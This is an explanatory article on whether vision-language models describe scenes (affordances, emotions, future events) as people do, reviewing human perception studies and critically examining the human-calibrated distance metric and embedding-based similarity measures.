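# Do vision-language models perceive scenes as humans do? Model and human judgements of affordances, emotion and future events

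## Human scene understanding and vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The GPT, Claude and Gemini families all include VLMs. Psychologists have begun to use them to label photographs, a job usually done by human volunteers, so it matters whether the models' answers resemble people's. The comparison also matters for theory because a VLM learns only from pictures and sentences, so whatever it gets right about a place must be learnable from them.

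A scene, in this research, is a picture of a place with its objects, its layout and any people in it. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) begins with a photograph of a second-hand shop. Anyone can name the kind of place and pick out an American flag and some vinyl records. They can also judge things that are not visible in the way the flag is, such as where one might sit down, how to walk through the shop, whether it would be a pleasant place to spend an hour, and what might look different five minutes later.

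An affordance is an action, such as sitting or walking, that a place or object makes possible for a given agent. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word. Affordances depend on the agent as well as the object, so a knee-high wall can be a seat for an adult and an obstacle for a toddler. To test affordances, Rosenberg and colleagues ask people to list what one might do in a scene, to tell a blind person how to walk through it, and to describe where they would sit to rest and why.

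Affect here means the feelings that an image or place would evoke. Psychologists often describe affect with two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how strongly it activates the person. Contentment on a quiet beach has positive valence and low arousal, while fear on a dark street has negative valence and high arousal. Researchers can ask people to rate a scene on these scales, or to describe in their own words what they would feel there and how safe they would be walking alone.

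Future prediction means saying what will happen next or how a scene will change. Some versions of the task require a particular forecast, such as what will look different in five minutes. Others require a judgement of how changeable a place is in general. For example, an airport terminal changes constantly, while a janitor's closet changes only when the janitor comes.

### What people grasp at a glance

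People easily judge affordances, emotion and future events in a scene, so it is reasonable to ask a model to do the same. Experimenters have measured how quickly people make at least some of these judgements.

In *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007) showed 22 students 90 greyscale photographs of everyday places for between 27 and 500 milliseconds each. A meaningless pattern then replaced the photograph to stop further processing, and the students typed what they had seen. Five scorers checked the 1,980 descriptions against a list of 105 attributes. After 107 milliseconds, about the length of one eye fixation, the students reported activities, such as a game or a social interaction, and most common kinds of place as accurately as after half a second. They needed longer for dogs, cats and birds. The list did not include emotions, so the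 experiment did not test how people perceive affect.

Greene and Oliva (2009), in *The Briefest of Glances*, measured how long a picture had to be visible for viewers to answer a set question about it correctly three times out of four. The thresholds ranged from 19 to 67 milliseconds. Viewers needed less time to judge a property of the whole scene, such as whether it was a large space or whether one could move through it, than to name it as a mountain or a lake. It seems that people can tell a place is navigable before they know what kind of place it is.

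It is much less certain that the mind has to work in that order. Brown University (2015) reported the doubts of Thomas Serre, who with Imri Sofer and Sébastien Crouzet had asked whether people sort scenes into indoor and outdoor before kitchen and bathroom only because the broader distinction is easier to see. *Category systems for real-world scenes* (Anderson, Graf and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people identify the narrower category first when experimenters choose images whose narrower categories are easier to tell apart. The same could be true of navigability. This objection applies to the order of perception but not to its speed.

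In a more recent experiment, Silson (2026) asked people to draw the routes out of a scene as well as detect them. *Navigational affordances emerge stably with brief stimulus exposure* describes how participants saw 50 indoor and outdoor scenes for between 33 and 528 milliseconds and drew the routes with a mouse. Another group drew them with the picture in view and no time limit. Silson then worked out which scenes had produced similar routes within each group, and correlated the groups' patterns (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship). The correlation with the group that had no time limit was 0.01 after 33 milliseconds, 0.22 after 66 and 0.61 after 132, but only 0.68 after 528. Each group had only 12 people, but an earlier experiment with different participants and only indoor scenes had produced nearly the same curve.

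The best evidence that affordances are central to how people think about places comes from a study of how they categorise scenes. In *Affordances Provide a Fundamental Categorization Principle for Visual Scenes*, Greene, Baldassano and colleagues (2014) ask which of three pictures belongs with a picture of a modern kitchen. A kitchen supply store contains the same objects, and a laundry room has a similar layout. People choose a medieval kitchen, which has neither, presumably because it is also used for cooking.

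To test the idea at scale, the team asked more than 2,000 people whether pairs of images belonged to the same category, over 5 million trials in all. The answers gave a measure of how far apart people place each pair of 311 kinds of scene. Other volunteers marked which of 227 everyday activities could take place in each kind of scene, using a list from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their days. Two kinds of scene are close on this second measure if they allow similar activities. The table gives the correlation between people's category judgements and several possible explanations of them.

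| What makes two kinds of scene similar | Correlation with human sorting |
|---|---|
| The actions possible there | 0.50 |
| Visual features from an image-recognition network | 0.39 |
| The objects they contain | 0.33 |
| The meanings of their names | 0.27 |
| Both indoor, both urban or both natural | 0.25 |
| Agreement among the human observers (the ceiling) | 0.76 |

Objects, visual features and actions are correlated, so the team also calculated how much of the variance in the human judgements each explained that the others did not. Actions explained 13.2%, visual features 2%, and objects 0.11%. The journal version, *Visual scenes are categorized by function* (2016), reports the same result.

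The result is strong, but all the explanations together accounted for only about 30% of the variance, while agreement among the observers implies that about 58% (the square of 0.76) could be explained. Roughly half of what people have in common when they sort scenes is therefore still unexplained. Anderson and colleagues add that an action needs an object to act on or a space to act in, so nobody could perceive affordances without also extracting objects and layout. They also note that the 311 categories were fine-grained, while the competing models of layout were built to separate a few broad ones. Function may matter more for telling a kitchen from a laundry room than for telling a forest from a beach.

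A system that could name every object in a thrift store but not say what people might do there would miss information that people pick up within a fraction of a second and use to decide what kind of place they are seeing.

### How a vision-language model works

Most VLMs join two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers that represent its content. A language model, trained on a large body of text to predict the next word, generates the answer.

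CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder that learned from captions. It was trained on about 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, according to *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes* (Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt, 2021). One network encodes the image and another encodes the text, and training adjusts both so that an image gets a high matching score with its own caption and a low one with the captions of other images. CLIP can therefore judge how well a sentence fits a picture, but it cannot generate text.

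Developers build a vision-language model by connecting an image encoder to a language model, typically through a small network that converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives words. They train the combined model on image-caption pairs until it produces fitting text for new pictures. They then give it instruction training, using many requests paired with good answers and often human ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions instead of just producing captions. Designs vary, and some developers train on images and text together from an early stage. The companies behind many of the best-known models do not disclose their training data.

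The model has no body at any point in this process. It has no height or tired legs, though both matter to a question about where to sit. It cannot walk round the counter to see what is behind it, since a photograph fixes the viewpoint. It cannot smell or touch the old clothes, and has only what people have written about such things. Movement may matter for learning to see. Rosenberg and colleagues cite studies in which infants, and children who had regained their sight through surgery, used their own motion to work out where one object ends and the next begins.

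The model could still succeed. According to the distributional hypothesis, patterns of co-occurrence in language, or in language and images, contain most of human conceptual knowledge. If sentences about benches and pictures of benches contain enough information about sitting, a system could learn where people sit without ever having sat. VLMs provide an unusually direct test of this hypothesis because they have learned such patterns without having the experience.

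### Three meanings of "perceive as humans do"

The claim that VLMs perceive scenes as humans do can mean that they give the same answers as people. For example, a model shown the thrift store and asked where to rest would name the places that people name. This meaning is the easiest to test, and most comparisons of models with people test it.

The claim that a model perceives scenes as humans do can also be about which parts of the image produce the answer. Two observers might both call a room a kitchen, one because of its general arrangement and the other because of an oven in the corner, but they would disagree if the oven were removed. Experimenters test this by altering pictures. Cafagna and colleagues covered the objects most typical of a scene with grey patches, one, two or three at a time, and CLIP's matching score for a description of the scene fell further with each object they hid.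 *The role of anchor objects in scene function understanding* reports a similar effect in people, who match an action to a scene more slowly and less accurately when the object that the action requires is missing. Difficulty in recognising the place explains only part of this effect. Because the two results come from different tasks, they do not show that CLIP and people rely on the same objects to the same degree. Testing that would require giving both the same altered images and the same question.

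Finally, the claim can be about whether the model experiences anything when it looks at the shop, as a person does. A model may write that the place would feel cosy, and nine people out of ten may write the same. Their answers would match just as closely if the model felt nothing and had learned only how people describe second-hand shops. The experiments on scenes test answers and, less often, which parts of the image those answers rely on. They do not test experience, and a high score on an emotion task is not evidence for it.

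### Why human agreement is the standard

Some questions about a picture have a correct answer, such as whether a shop sells vinyl records. There is no such answer to look up for how safe a stranger would feel there or how beautiful the place is. What will happen in the next five minutes often can't be checked either, because only the photograph is available. Several futures are consistent with it, so a model that predicts a new customer is not wrong just because no customer came.

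Researchers can measure whether a model's answer is one that a person might have given. The standard is then how closely people agree with one another on the task. People who sort scenes agree with one another only up to a correlation of 0.76, so it would make no sense to expect closer agreement from a model. On a question that divides people, such as what emotion a place evokes, a model can differ more from any one person and still count as humanlike. The standard also depends on whom the researchers ask. Of the 2,043 people who wrote descriptions for Rosenberg and colleagues, 1,902 lived in the United States, so "human" here mostly means English-speaking Americans who take part in online studies.

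Ratings are easy to compare because they are already numbers, but free descriptions can mean nearly the same thing while sharing hardly a word, as with "I'd take the sofa in the corner" and "the couch at the back looks comfortable". Researchers therefore use a separate language model, trained for the purpose, to convert each text into an embedding, a list of usually several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together.

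One can picture an embedding as an arrow from a common starting point, with the numbers giving its direction. Two texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between the arrows is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they stand at right angles, and the cosine distance is one minus that cosine:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a sum of products of 0.8 and both lengths are 1, so the distance is 0.2. Arrows that point in the same direction have a distance of 0.

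A distance of 0.2 between a model's description and a person's might be a serious mismatch on a task where people all write the same thing, but a very good result on one where their descriptions vary widely. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore rescale the raw distance to a human-calibrated distance (HCD), on which 0 is the typical variation among people and 1 is as far off as a description of a different image.

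## How the similarity of human and model descriptions is measured

Researchers have compared models' free descriptions of a scene with the best description any person wrote of it, and with the whole spread of human descriptions. HCD is based on that spread.

### Scoring against the best human description

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, had 20 online workers describe each of 200 pictures. Half the pictures were film frames of complicated social situations, and half came from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Then 50 other people each saw the 20 descriptions of a picture in four groups of five, with two descriptions of other pictures mixed in to catch inattentive voters, and voted for the best match in each group. The groups differed from voter to voter, so a mediocre description could not win just because it always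 appeared beside bad ones. The description with the most votes became the reference, or "gold standard".

The models had to guess in one sentence what was happening in the picture. The researchers scored each sentence by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the gold standard, using 3,072-dimensional embeddings from Gemini and GPT. To compare the models with good and poor human writers, they also scored the four human descriptions ranked just below the gold standard in the vote and the four ranked last.

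The cosine is useful only if it tracks human judgements of similarity, so the researchers compared the two. Raters (16 according to the paper's methods, 20 according to its results) judged how similar the gold standard was to descriptions from three older captioning systems. For all three systems, the cosine correlated better with individual raters than the raters did with one another. BERTScore, an earlier automatic measure, correlated with raters only as well as they did with one another.

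A score that correlates with human raters more strongly than they correlate with each other does not show that it is better than a human judge. Suppose that each rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise, and that two raters correlate at 0.49. The shared opinion would then correlate at 0.7 with each rater, because only one side of the comparison is noisy. A score that correlated at 0.55 with the raters would exceed their correlation with each other and still miss more than a third of the variance in the shared opinion.

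The choice of systems is a bigger limitation. The oldest of the three, from 2017, described a town where people were fleeing a fire as "A group of people sitting in front of a building". Almost any measure would score this as unlike the gold standard. The researchers used the same score on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, which rarely make such large errors, but the raters judged none of those models' descriptions. The check is good evidence that the score can distinguish a bad description from a decent one, but it provides little evidence on whether the score can rank two good ones.

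The score falls when a description contains mistakes. It averaged 0.71 when the researchers found no error, 0.47 when the model had recognised an important object but left it out, and 0.38 when the model had invented an object. But the older systems made most of the errors, and their descriptions were probably worse in other ways, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the errors. Even descriptions without errors fell short of a perfect score, so much of the gap must come from choices of emphasis and wording.

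### HCD step by step

Where would you sit to rest? How would it feel to be there? No single description deserves to be the gold standard for questions like these, which is why Rosenberg and colleagues compared models with the spread of human answers. They calculated HCD separately for each image, task and embedding model:

1. Convert every human description of the image into an embedding of length 1, average them, and rescale the average to length 1. The result is the human centre, a kind of average answer.
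2. Leave out one person, recalculate the centre from everyone else, and measure the cosine distance from that person's description to it. Repeat this for each person. The typical distance is the lower bound, LB. Without leaving the person out, their own description would pull the centre towards itself and make people look more typical than they are.
3. Measure the distances from the human descriptions of this image to the centres of all the other images. The upper bound, UB, is the 95th percentile of such distances, which means that only 5% of them are larger.
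4. Take the median distance between the human and model embeddings, dHM, and see where it falls between the two bounds:

HCD = (dHM − LB) / (UB − LB)

For example, if LB is 0.33, UB is 0.80 and dHM is 0.42, the model's distance is 0.09 above that of the typical person (LB). The bounds are 0.47 apart, so HCD is 0.09/0.47, or about 0.19. The table gives HCD for other values of dHM with the same bounds.

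| dHM | HCD | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.70 | The model's description coincides with the human centre |
| 0.33 | 0 | It is as far from the centre as a typical person's |
| 0.42 | 0.19 | It is somewhat further away than a typical person's |
| 0.80 | 1 | It is as far away as a human description of a very different image |
| 0.90 | 1.21 | It is further away still |

A score below 0 means that the model's answer is closer to the average human answer than people's own answers usually are, not that the model understands the scene better. Rosenberg and colleagues interpret negative scores as a sign of homogeneity, because the models give the common answer without the quirks of individuals. They call scores above 1 catastrophic failures and suggest refusals, invented content and misunderstood tasks as causes.

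### Distance to a person or to the centre?

This formula is ambiguous. The paper defines dHM as the median distance between human and model embeddings, which sounds like a distance from the model to individual people, whereas LB is a distance from a person to the centre. If the formula mixed these two kinds of distance, a score of 0 would no longer mean "like a typical person".

To see why, suppose that ten people describe a picture and that any two of their embeddings have a cosine of 0.5. If one person is left out, the average of the other nine embeddings has a squared length of (9 × 1 + 72 × 0.5) / 81, or about 0.556, because each embedding has a dot product of 1 with itself and each of the 72 ordered pairs of different embeddings has a dot product of 0.5. The length of the average is about 0.745. The tenth person's embedding has a dot product of 0.5 with the average, so the cosine is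 0.5 / 0.745, or 0.67, and LB is 0.33.

The distance between any two of these people, however, is 0.50. People are closer to the average than to each other because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each person. If dHM were a person-to-person distance, an ordinary human in the model's place would score (0.50 − 0.33) / 0.47, or about 0.36.

The paper's other statements suggest that dHM is the distance to the human centroid. The paper says scores are negative when the model's descriptions cluster more tightly around that centroid than individual human responses do. In a follow-up experiment, new participants answered the sitting and navigation questions from written descriptions of the scenes instead of the pictures, and their HCD was calculated as if they were a model. The researchers expected a score of 0 if the text was as good as the picture, and the participants scored 0.04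 on sitting and 0.18 on navigation. These scores would be hard to get with a person-to-person distance, which would have given a clearly positive score even to people who had seen the pictures. This reading of dHM is an inference from the text, and the exact calculation is in the code that the team has posted on the Open Science Framework.

For a given image and task, both versions would rank the models in almost the same order, because the average distance from a model's description to a set of human embeddings depends only on the cosine between the description and the centre. The order could differ slightly because the paper uses a median. The ambiguity affects comparisons between tasks more. The person-to-person distance exceeds LB by 0.17 when the cosine between people is 0.5, but by 0.12 when it is 0.7. A formula that mixed the two distances would therefore penalise models more on tasks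 where people disagree more, and could make models look weaker on those tasks even if they were not.

### Problems with the scale

Even if dHM is the distance to the centre, a score of 0 shows only that the model is as far from the average answer as people are. The model could differ from that average in a way that no person does, so the score doesn't justify the paper's description of such a model as statistically indistinguishable from people. For example, if everyone who departs from the usual answer about where to sit prefers the floor or the window ledge, a model that preferred the ceiling might get the same score.

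The upper bound is lenient because UB is a 95th percentile, so a score of 1 corresponds to one of the worst mismatches between images. If the average distance to the centre of a wrong image were 0.70 in the example above, a good description of the wrong picture would score 0.79 on average. The share of scores above 1 therefore probably understates how often a model's answer has nothing to do with the picture.

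The distance between the bounds also varies between tasks. When people give answers that would suit many places, such as "I would take the nearest chair", the descriptions of different images are close together, which lowers UB. If UB were 0.60 in the example instead of 0.80, the same dHM of 0.42 would give an HCD of 0.33 instead of 0.19. Comparing two tasks therefore requires the bounds as well as the scores, because a higher score can come from a model that is further from people or from bounds that are closer together.

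Careless volunteers raise the lower bound, which makes models look more human. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) measure how much descriptions change when an object disappears from a picture. To limit the influence of careless volunteers, they discarded human descriptions that were too unlike the others, which removed only 62 of 16,665. Such a filter can also remove sincere but unusual answers, which matters more for questions about feelings than for questions about what is in the picture.

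### What embeddings may confuse

Both methods use the cosine between embeddings, but the same cosine can indicate quite different degrees of similarity in different embedding models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six embedding models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 in one model and 0.19 in another. HCD handles this problem well because its bounds come from the same embedding model as the score. It doesn't solve the problem when embedding models differ on which of two pairs is more similar, which happened in 8% to 15% of Tacheny's comparisons.

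Length is a bigger problem. In the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, people wrote 14 words on average and models wrote 56, and the cosine between texts can depend on their length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 long Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words and measured the average cosine between comments at each length. As the comments got longer, the cosine rose from 0.904 to 0.968 in DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences, and from 0.452 to 0.612 in BGE, which is trained to do so. In a version of MPNet that was also trained to compare sentences, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

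Other evidence suggests that the size of the effect depends on the embedding model. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) used embeddings from a general language model, Mistral-7B, and found that the ratio of two texts' lengths accounted for 23% of the variance in cosine similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) tested a sentence embedding on 4,410 examples and found no trace of length strong enough to matter.

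HCD's calibration does not remove this effect, because LB and UB come entirely from short human texts and the length of the models' descriptions affects only dHM. The effect is probably small in MPNet, one of the three embedding models that Rosenberg and colleagues used. They also used RoBERTa, and the version they cite, like DeBERTa, was not trained to compare sentences. In DeBERTa, random Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.924, so nearly the whole scale from similar to unrelated fits into a few hundredths, and a change in length can move a text by about as much. The problem is serious if RoBERTa behaves the same way, but less so if the team used a version with further training on sentence pairs.

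Length is still an unlikely explanation for differences between tasks, because the models' descriptions were about equally long on every group of tasks. But it could easily distort the overall level of the scores. Liu and Shu found that the direction of the effect differed between embedding models, so it is hard to guess whether length makes the models look better or worse. Cutting the models' descriptions to human length and recalculating HCD would settle the matter with little effort.

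There is less evidence on style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people and language models on the same topics. In MPNet's embeddings, the two sets were about equally varied, with an average distance between essays of 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. In embeddings designed to capture style, the human essays were about four times as varied. MPNet therefore seems to miss much of what makes model prose sound alike, though it could still place human and model essays in different parts of the embedding space. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave language models samples of a person's writing to imitate. As the style became more similar, scores meant to measure similarity of content also rose slightly, and the researchers suspect that shared words and phrases were responsible. Some of the distance between a person's description and a model's may therefore come only from wording,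 such as "couch" versus "comfortable seating".

Negation produces the opposite error, making contradictory answers look alike. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) found that MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but 0.78 with a sentence stating that there is no doubt about it. After they retrained the model on negated and hedged sentences, the figures were 0.39 and 0.85, so the fault can be fixed. Most general-purpose embedding models tested in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) failed a similar simple test. This is a problem for research on affordances, which needs to distinguish "you can walk through there" from "you can't walk through there".

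### Why three embedding models

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated every score with MPNet, RoBERTa and CLIP so that their results would not depend on the peculiarities of one embedding. This was a sensible precaution for a measure based on a centre. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (2026) used different embedding models to calculate several measures of how people move from one concept to the next, and the models agreed least about the distance to the centre.

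Averaging the scores of three models reduces errors only to the extent that the models have different faults. CLIP learned from pictures and captions, so its faults probably differ from those of the other two, but it may be poor at comparing texts. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or images was more alike, and checked whether embedding models chose the same pair. The best text-only model agreed with people 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. CLIP and similar models did worst when both pairs consisted of words, and some fell below 50%. The test used randomly chosen single words, and people barely agreed with one another about them, so it is a rough guide to how CLIP handles sentences. Insensitivity to negation is so common that all three models may well share it, and averaging would not correct a shared fault.

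### A typical answer or a good one

The two methods reward different answers. Suppose that half the visitors to the thrift store would sit on the sofa and half in the armchair. A vote for the best description selects one of these answers, and a model that gives the other loses points for an answer that half of all people gave. The human centre lies between the two answers, so a model that mentions both the sofa and the armchair may come closer to it than any individual does, and get a negative HCD for an answer that nobody wrote. Models that write four times as much as people can easily cover several options.

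HCD is therefore better than a gold standard for questions on which people disagree, as long as a negative score does not count as a success. The gold standard is better for questions like "what is happening here?", where some people notice more than others. If most viewers miss a syringe in a nurse's hand, the average description misses it too, and HCD penalises a model for mentioning it. Under the gold standard, voters can reward the one person who saw it. Neither method can reward a model for noticing something that none of the 20 writers saw.

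Neither method measures whether an answer would work. Directions that send a blind person into a table can score well by either method if they mention the same door, aisle and counter as the directions that lead safely out of the shop.

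## Free descriptions compared across 15 tasks

Rosenberg and colleagues designed HCD for an experiment in which 18 VLMs and 2,043 people described the same photographs. The models' descriptions were close to people's on most of the 15 tasks but further off on affordances. The team argues that better prompts do not close this gap and that it has not shrunk in newer models. There is good evidence for the gap but little about newer models.

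### The experiment

The team used 40 previously unreleased photographs of real places, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The 15 tasks fall into five groups: general knowledge (the kind of place and the objects in it), sensory experience, affordances, affect and future prediction. The instructions were short. For walking directions, for example, people had to imagine "telling a blind person next to you how to walk through this scene" and write one to three sentences.

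Ten people answered each task for each photograph, giving 6,000 human descriptions, or about three per participant. The models came from six families (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral), and the newest was from 2025. Each model produced 100 descriptions per photograph and prompt, for a total of 3.24 million descriptions and about 180 million words across 15 tasks and three versions of each prompt.

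The three versions of the prompt were the instructions given to people, a VLM-generated version, and a custom version the team optimised with GPT-4o. If a model does badly with the human instructions but well with the others, it probably has the relevant knowledge but needs a different kind of prompt to use it.

The team averaged the scores over the photographs, leaving one score for each combination of model, task, prompt and embedding model, or 2,430 in all. It then estimated the effect of each task group with a regression that treated the 18 models and 15 tasks as samples from larger populations. The precision of these estimates depends mostly on the number of tasks, so the millions of descriptions add little to it.

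### The size of the affordance gap

Affordance descriptions scored 0.178 higher than the average of the other four groups, meaning they were less like human descriptions. The standard error of 0.047 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.28, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Task group and prompt together explained only 11% of the variation in scores, so affordance scores overlapped a lot with those of the other groups.

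Rosenberg and colleagues describe the difference as about 18 percentage points of the human range. This figure is a share of a distance between embeddings, so it doesn't mean that 18% of the content was wrong. Farzulla (2026), in *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, withdrew a similar interpretation of his own earlier results, in which he had converted cosine similarities into percentages of meaning. He now points out that a cosine of 0.5 does not mean that half the meaning is preserved.

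The figure of 0.178 is also an average over the three prompts, which had very different effects. The table shows the HCD that the regression coefficients imply for each group and prompt on the tasks the team classed as general. The figures for the more specific tasks are within about 0.03 of these.

| Task group | Human instructions | VLM-generated prompt | Custom prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
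| Affordances | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Sensory | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Affect | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Future | 0.14 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Affordances minus the average of the other four | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Affordances stand out mainly for how little prompting helps. With the instructions that people received, the models did about as badly on sensory tasks as on affordances. Better prompts removed most of the deficit on sensory and affect tasks and lowered scores on future tasks, but made no detectable difference to affordances. As a result, the affordance gap more than doubled when the custom prompt replaced the human instructions.

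Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that models have hidden ability on the other tasks which a good prompt can elicit, and that on affordances they may need a different kind of training. This is plausible, but language models helped to write both alternative prompts. If GPT-4o can't talk about sitting down as people do, it is unlikely to write a prompt that helps another model do so. The experiment shows that these prompts did not help with affordances, not that no prompt would. The second experiment, described later, tried a prompt that the researchers had amended themselves.

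The wording of affordance questions probably had some effect on the models' answers. Farzulla asked two VLMs to name three objects in a picture and say what each could be used for, varying the wording of the question and the role the model was asked to play. In Qwen3.5-9B, changing the role changed the answers slightly more than changing the wording did, by 0.015 in cosine distance, but the confidence interval for this difference included zero. In a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, changing the wording changed the answers more, by 0.027. Wording can therefore change affordance descriptions, but in the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues the new descriptions were no closer to human ones.

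### The same comparison with raw distances

The team also presented the comparison at the May 2026 meeting of the Vision Sciences Society (VSS). Their abstract, *Humans vs. AI* (Stadhard, Rosenberg et al., 2026), reports results for 15 models and uses plain cosine distances instead of HCD. It probably describes an earlier stage of the work than the March paper, since VSS's *Regular Abstract Submission Guidelines & Policies* set a December deadline for the previous year's meeting.

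Affordances were again the hardest group, with an average distance of 0.29, compared with 0.23 for affect and 0.22 for general knowledge, the easiest group.

The affordance gap appears in both raw distances and HCD. Raw distances do not depend on the bounds used to calculate HCD, so those bounds are less likely to have produced the gap. HCD also accounts for how much people disagree with one another, which raw distances do not.

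The models did best on general knowledge when measured by raw distance, but best on predicting the future when measured by HCD. This is probably because people's forecasts differ more than their descriptions of what is in a room, so a given distance from the average forecast is less unusual for a person. Some of the change may also come from differences in the sets of models.

The models' descriptions were also longer in the paper, averaging 56 words compared with 28 in the conference abstract, while the human average was 14.4 in both. Adding three models would fully explain the increase only if those three averaged almost 200 words per description, so the prompts or the sampling probably changed too. The gap appeared at both lengths, which is further evidence that long answers do not cause it.

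### Differences between model families

A model's family mattered more than the task group. Compared with Claude models, Gemini models scored 0.12 lower and GPT models 0.06 lower, which put them closer to people. Mistral models scored 0.11 higher, Llama models 0.21 higher and DeepSeek models 0.44 higher. These estimates control for whether a model's weights are public, and public weights were associated with a score 0.16 lower. A DeepSeek model with public weights therefore scored about 0.40 higher than a closed Gemini model, more than twice the affordance gap. Some DeepSeek models could process only a small amount of text at once, which may have raised their scores.

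Stadhard and colleagues found that models with public weights did worse overall, with an average distance of 0.28 against 0.21 for closed models. This is compatible with the later result if the poor scores come from particular model families rather than from openness. Either way, general claims about how VLMs describe scenes hide large differences between models, and results from one family are a poor guide to another.

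### Scores below 0 and above 1

An average HCD can hide scores below 0, which indicate unusually typical answers, and scores above 1, which indicate a very poor match. Rosenberg and colleagues report the share of each kind of score for every task group.

| Task group | Below 0 | From 0 to 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 14.0% | 84.8% | 1.2% |
| Affordances | 13.8% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
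| Sensory | 37.4% | 54.0% | 8.6% |
| Affect | 40.7% | 54.4% | 4.9% |
| Future | 54.7% | 45.1% | 0.2% |

More than half of the scores on future tasks, and two fifths of those on affect tasks, were below 0. The good averages on these tasks therefore come partly from answers that cluster around the middle of the human range. If half of a model's scores are −0.2 and half are 0.2, the average is 0, which looks exactly human, even though half of the answers are closer to the average human answer than a typical person's and the other half are further from it.

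The clustering makes the affordance gap look larger than it would if scores below 0 were counted as 0. If those scores averaged −0.2, say, this change would reduce the gap from about 0.18 to about 0.13. Roughly a quarter of the original gap would then be due to the models' conventional answers elsewhere.

It also affects the results on prompting. The custom prompt almost tripled the odds of a score below 0, and the VLM-generated prompt multiplied them by about 2.5. On affect tasks, the custom prompt moved the average from 0.29 to 0.07, and most of that change brought the answers closer to human ones. On future tasks, the average went from 0.14 to −0.03, so the answers ended up more conventional than a typical person's, and it is doubtful that the drop below 0 was an improvement.

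*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) finds the same lack of variety in models' answers to written prompts in many languages. The average cosine similarity was 0.857 between repeated answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. The human figure comes from only about three people per prompt. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than the models'.

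*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings and multiple-choice answers instead of free text. It tested 50 models on the questions from 258 psychology experiments, ten times each. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, the most of any model the paper reports on. The figure was 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus.

Scores above 1 were rare, but they were more common on affordance and sensory tasks than on general knowledge. Rosenberg and colleagues take these high scores as a sign that the models fundamentally misunderstand the tasks. The scores alone can't show that, because a refusal or an empty answer can also produce a very high score.

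Farzulla found that empty object lists had exaggerated the disagreement about affordances in an earlier version of his study. Of 3,213 answers from a Qwen model, 363 contained an empty list, and 307 of these came from prompts that told the model to act as a chef. His program had compared the empty lists with real answers as if they were descriptions. When he removed them, the average similarity between answers to different prompts rose from 0.415 to 0.511.

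The extreme scores explain only a small part of the affordance gap. They were 5 percentage points more common on affordances than on general knowledge. If each was about 1 higher than an ordinary score, they would add 0.05 to the affordance average, but the two groups differ by about 0.17. Most of the gap comes from ordinary answers that were somewhat less human than usual. Sensory tasks had even more scores above 1 and also many below 0, so on those tasks the models tended either to give a very typical answer or to miss badly.

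### How the models write

The models' descriptions were longer and less varied than the human ones. The proportion of different words in a description was 0.89 for people and 0.78 for models, but this comparison is unfair to the models because longer texts repeat words like "the" more often. In the conference abstract, where the models wrote half as much, their figure was 0.84.

A better test is lexical entropy, which is high when a text uses many different words about equally often. The models had lower entropy than people even when the team compared descriptions of equal length. The team also measured how similar in meaning the words within each description were. As descriptions got longer, their words came to differ more in meaning, but less so for models than for people. Extra words therefore seem to add less new content when they come from a model than from a person.

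The models' texts were also more positive. The team measured sentiment with VADER, a program that looks up emotional words in a list, and the average score was 26.4 for models and 9.7 for people on a scale from −100 to 100. Some of this difference probably comes from length, because VADER adds up the values of the emotional words in a text and then compresses the total into a fixed range. By its formula, these scores correspond to totals of about 1.1 for models and 0.4 for people. The models' total is less than three times as high, although they wrote four times as many words. Converting averages in this way is only a rough check, but it suggests that the models may not have been more positive per word. Their descriptions as a whole would still give a reader a more positive picture of the place.

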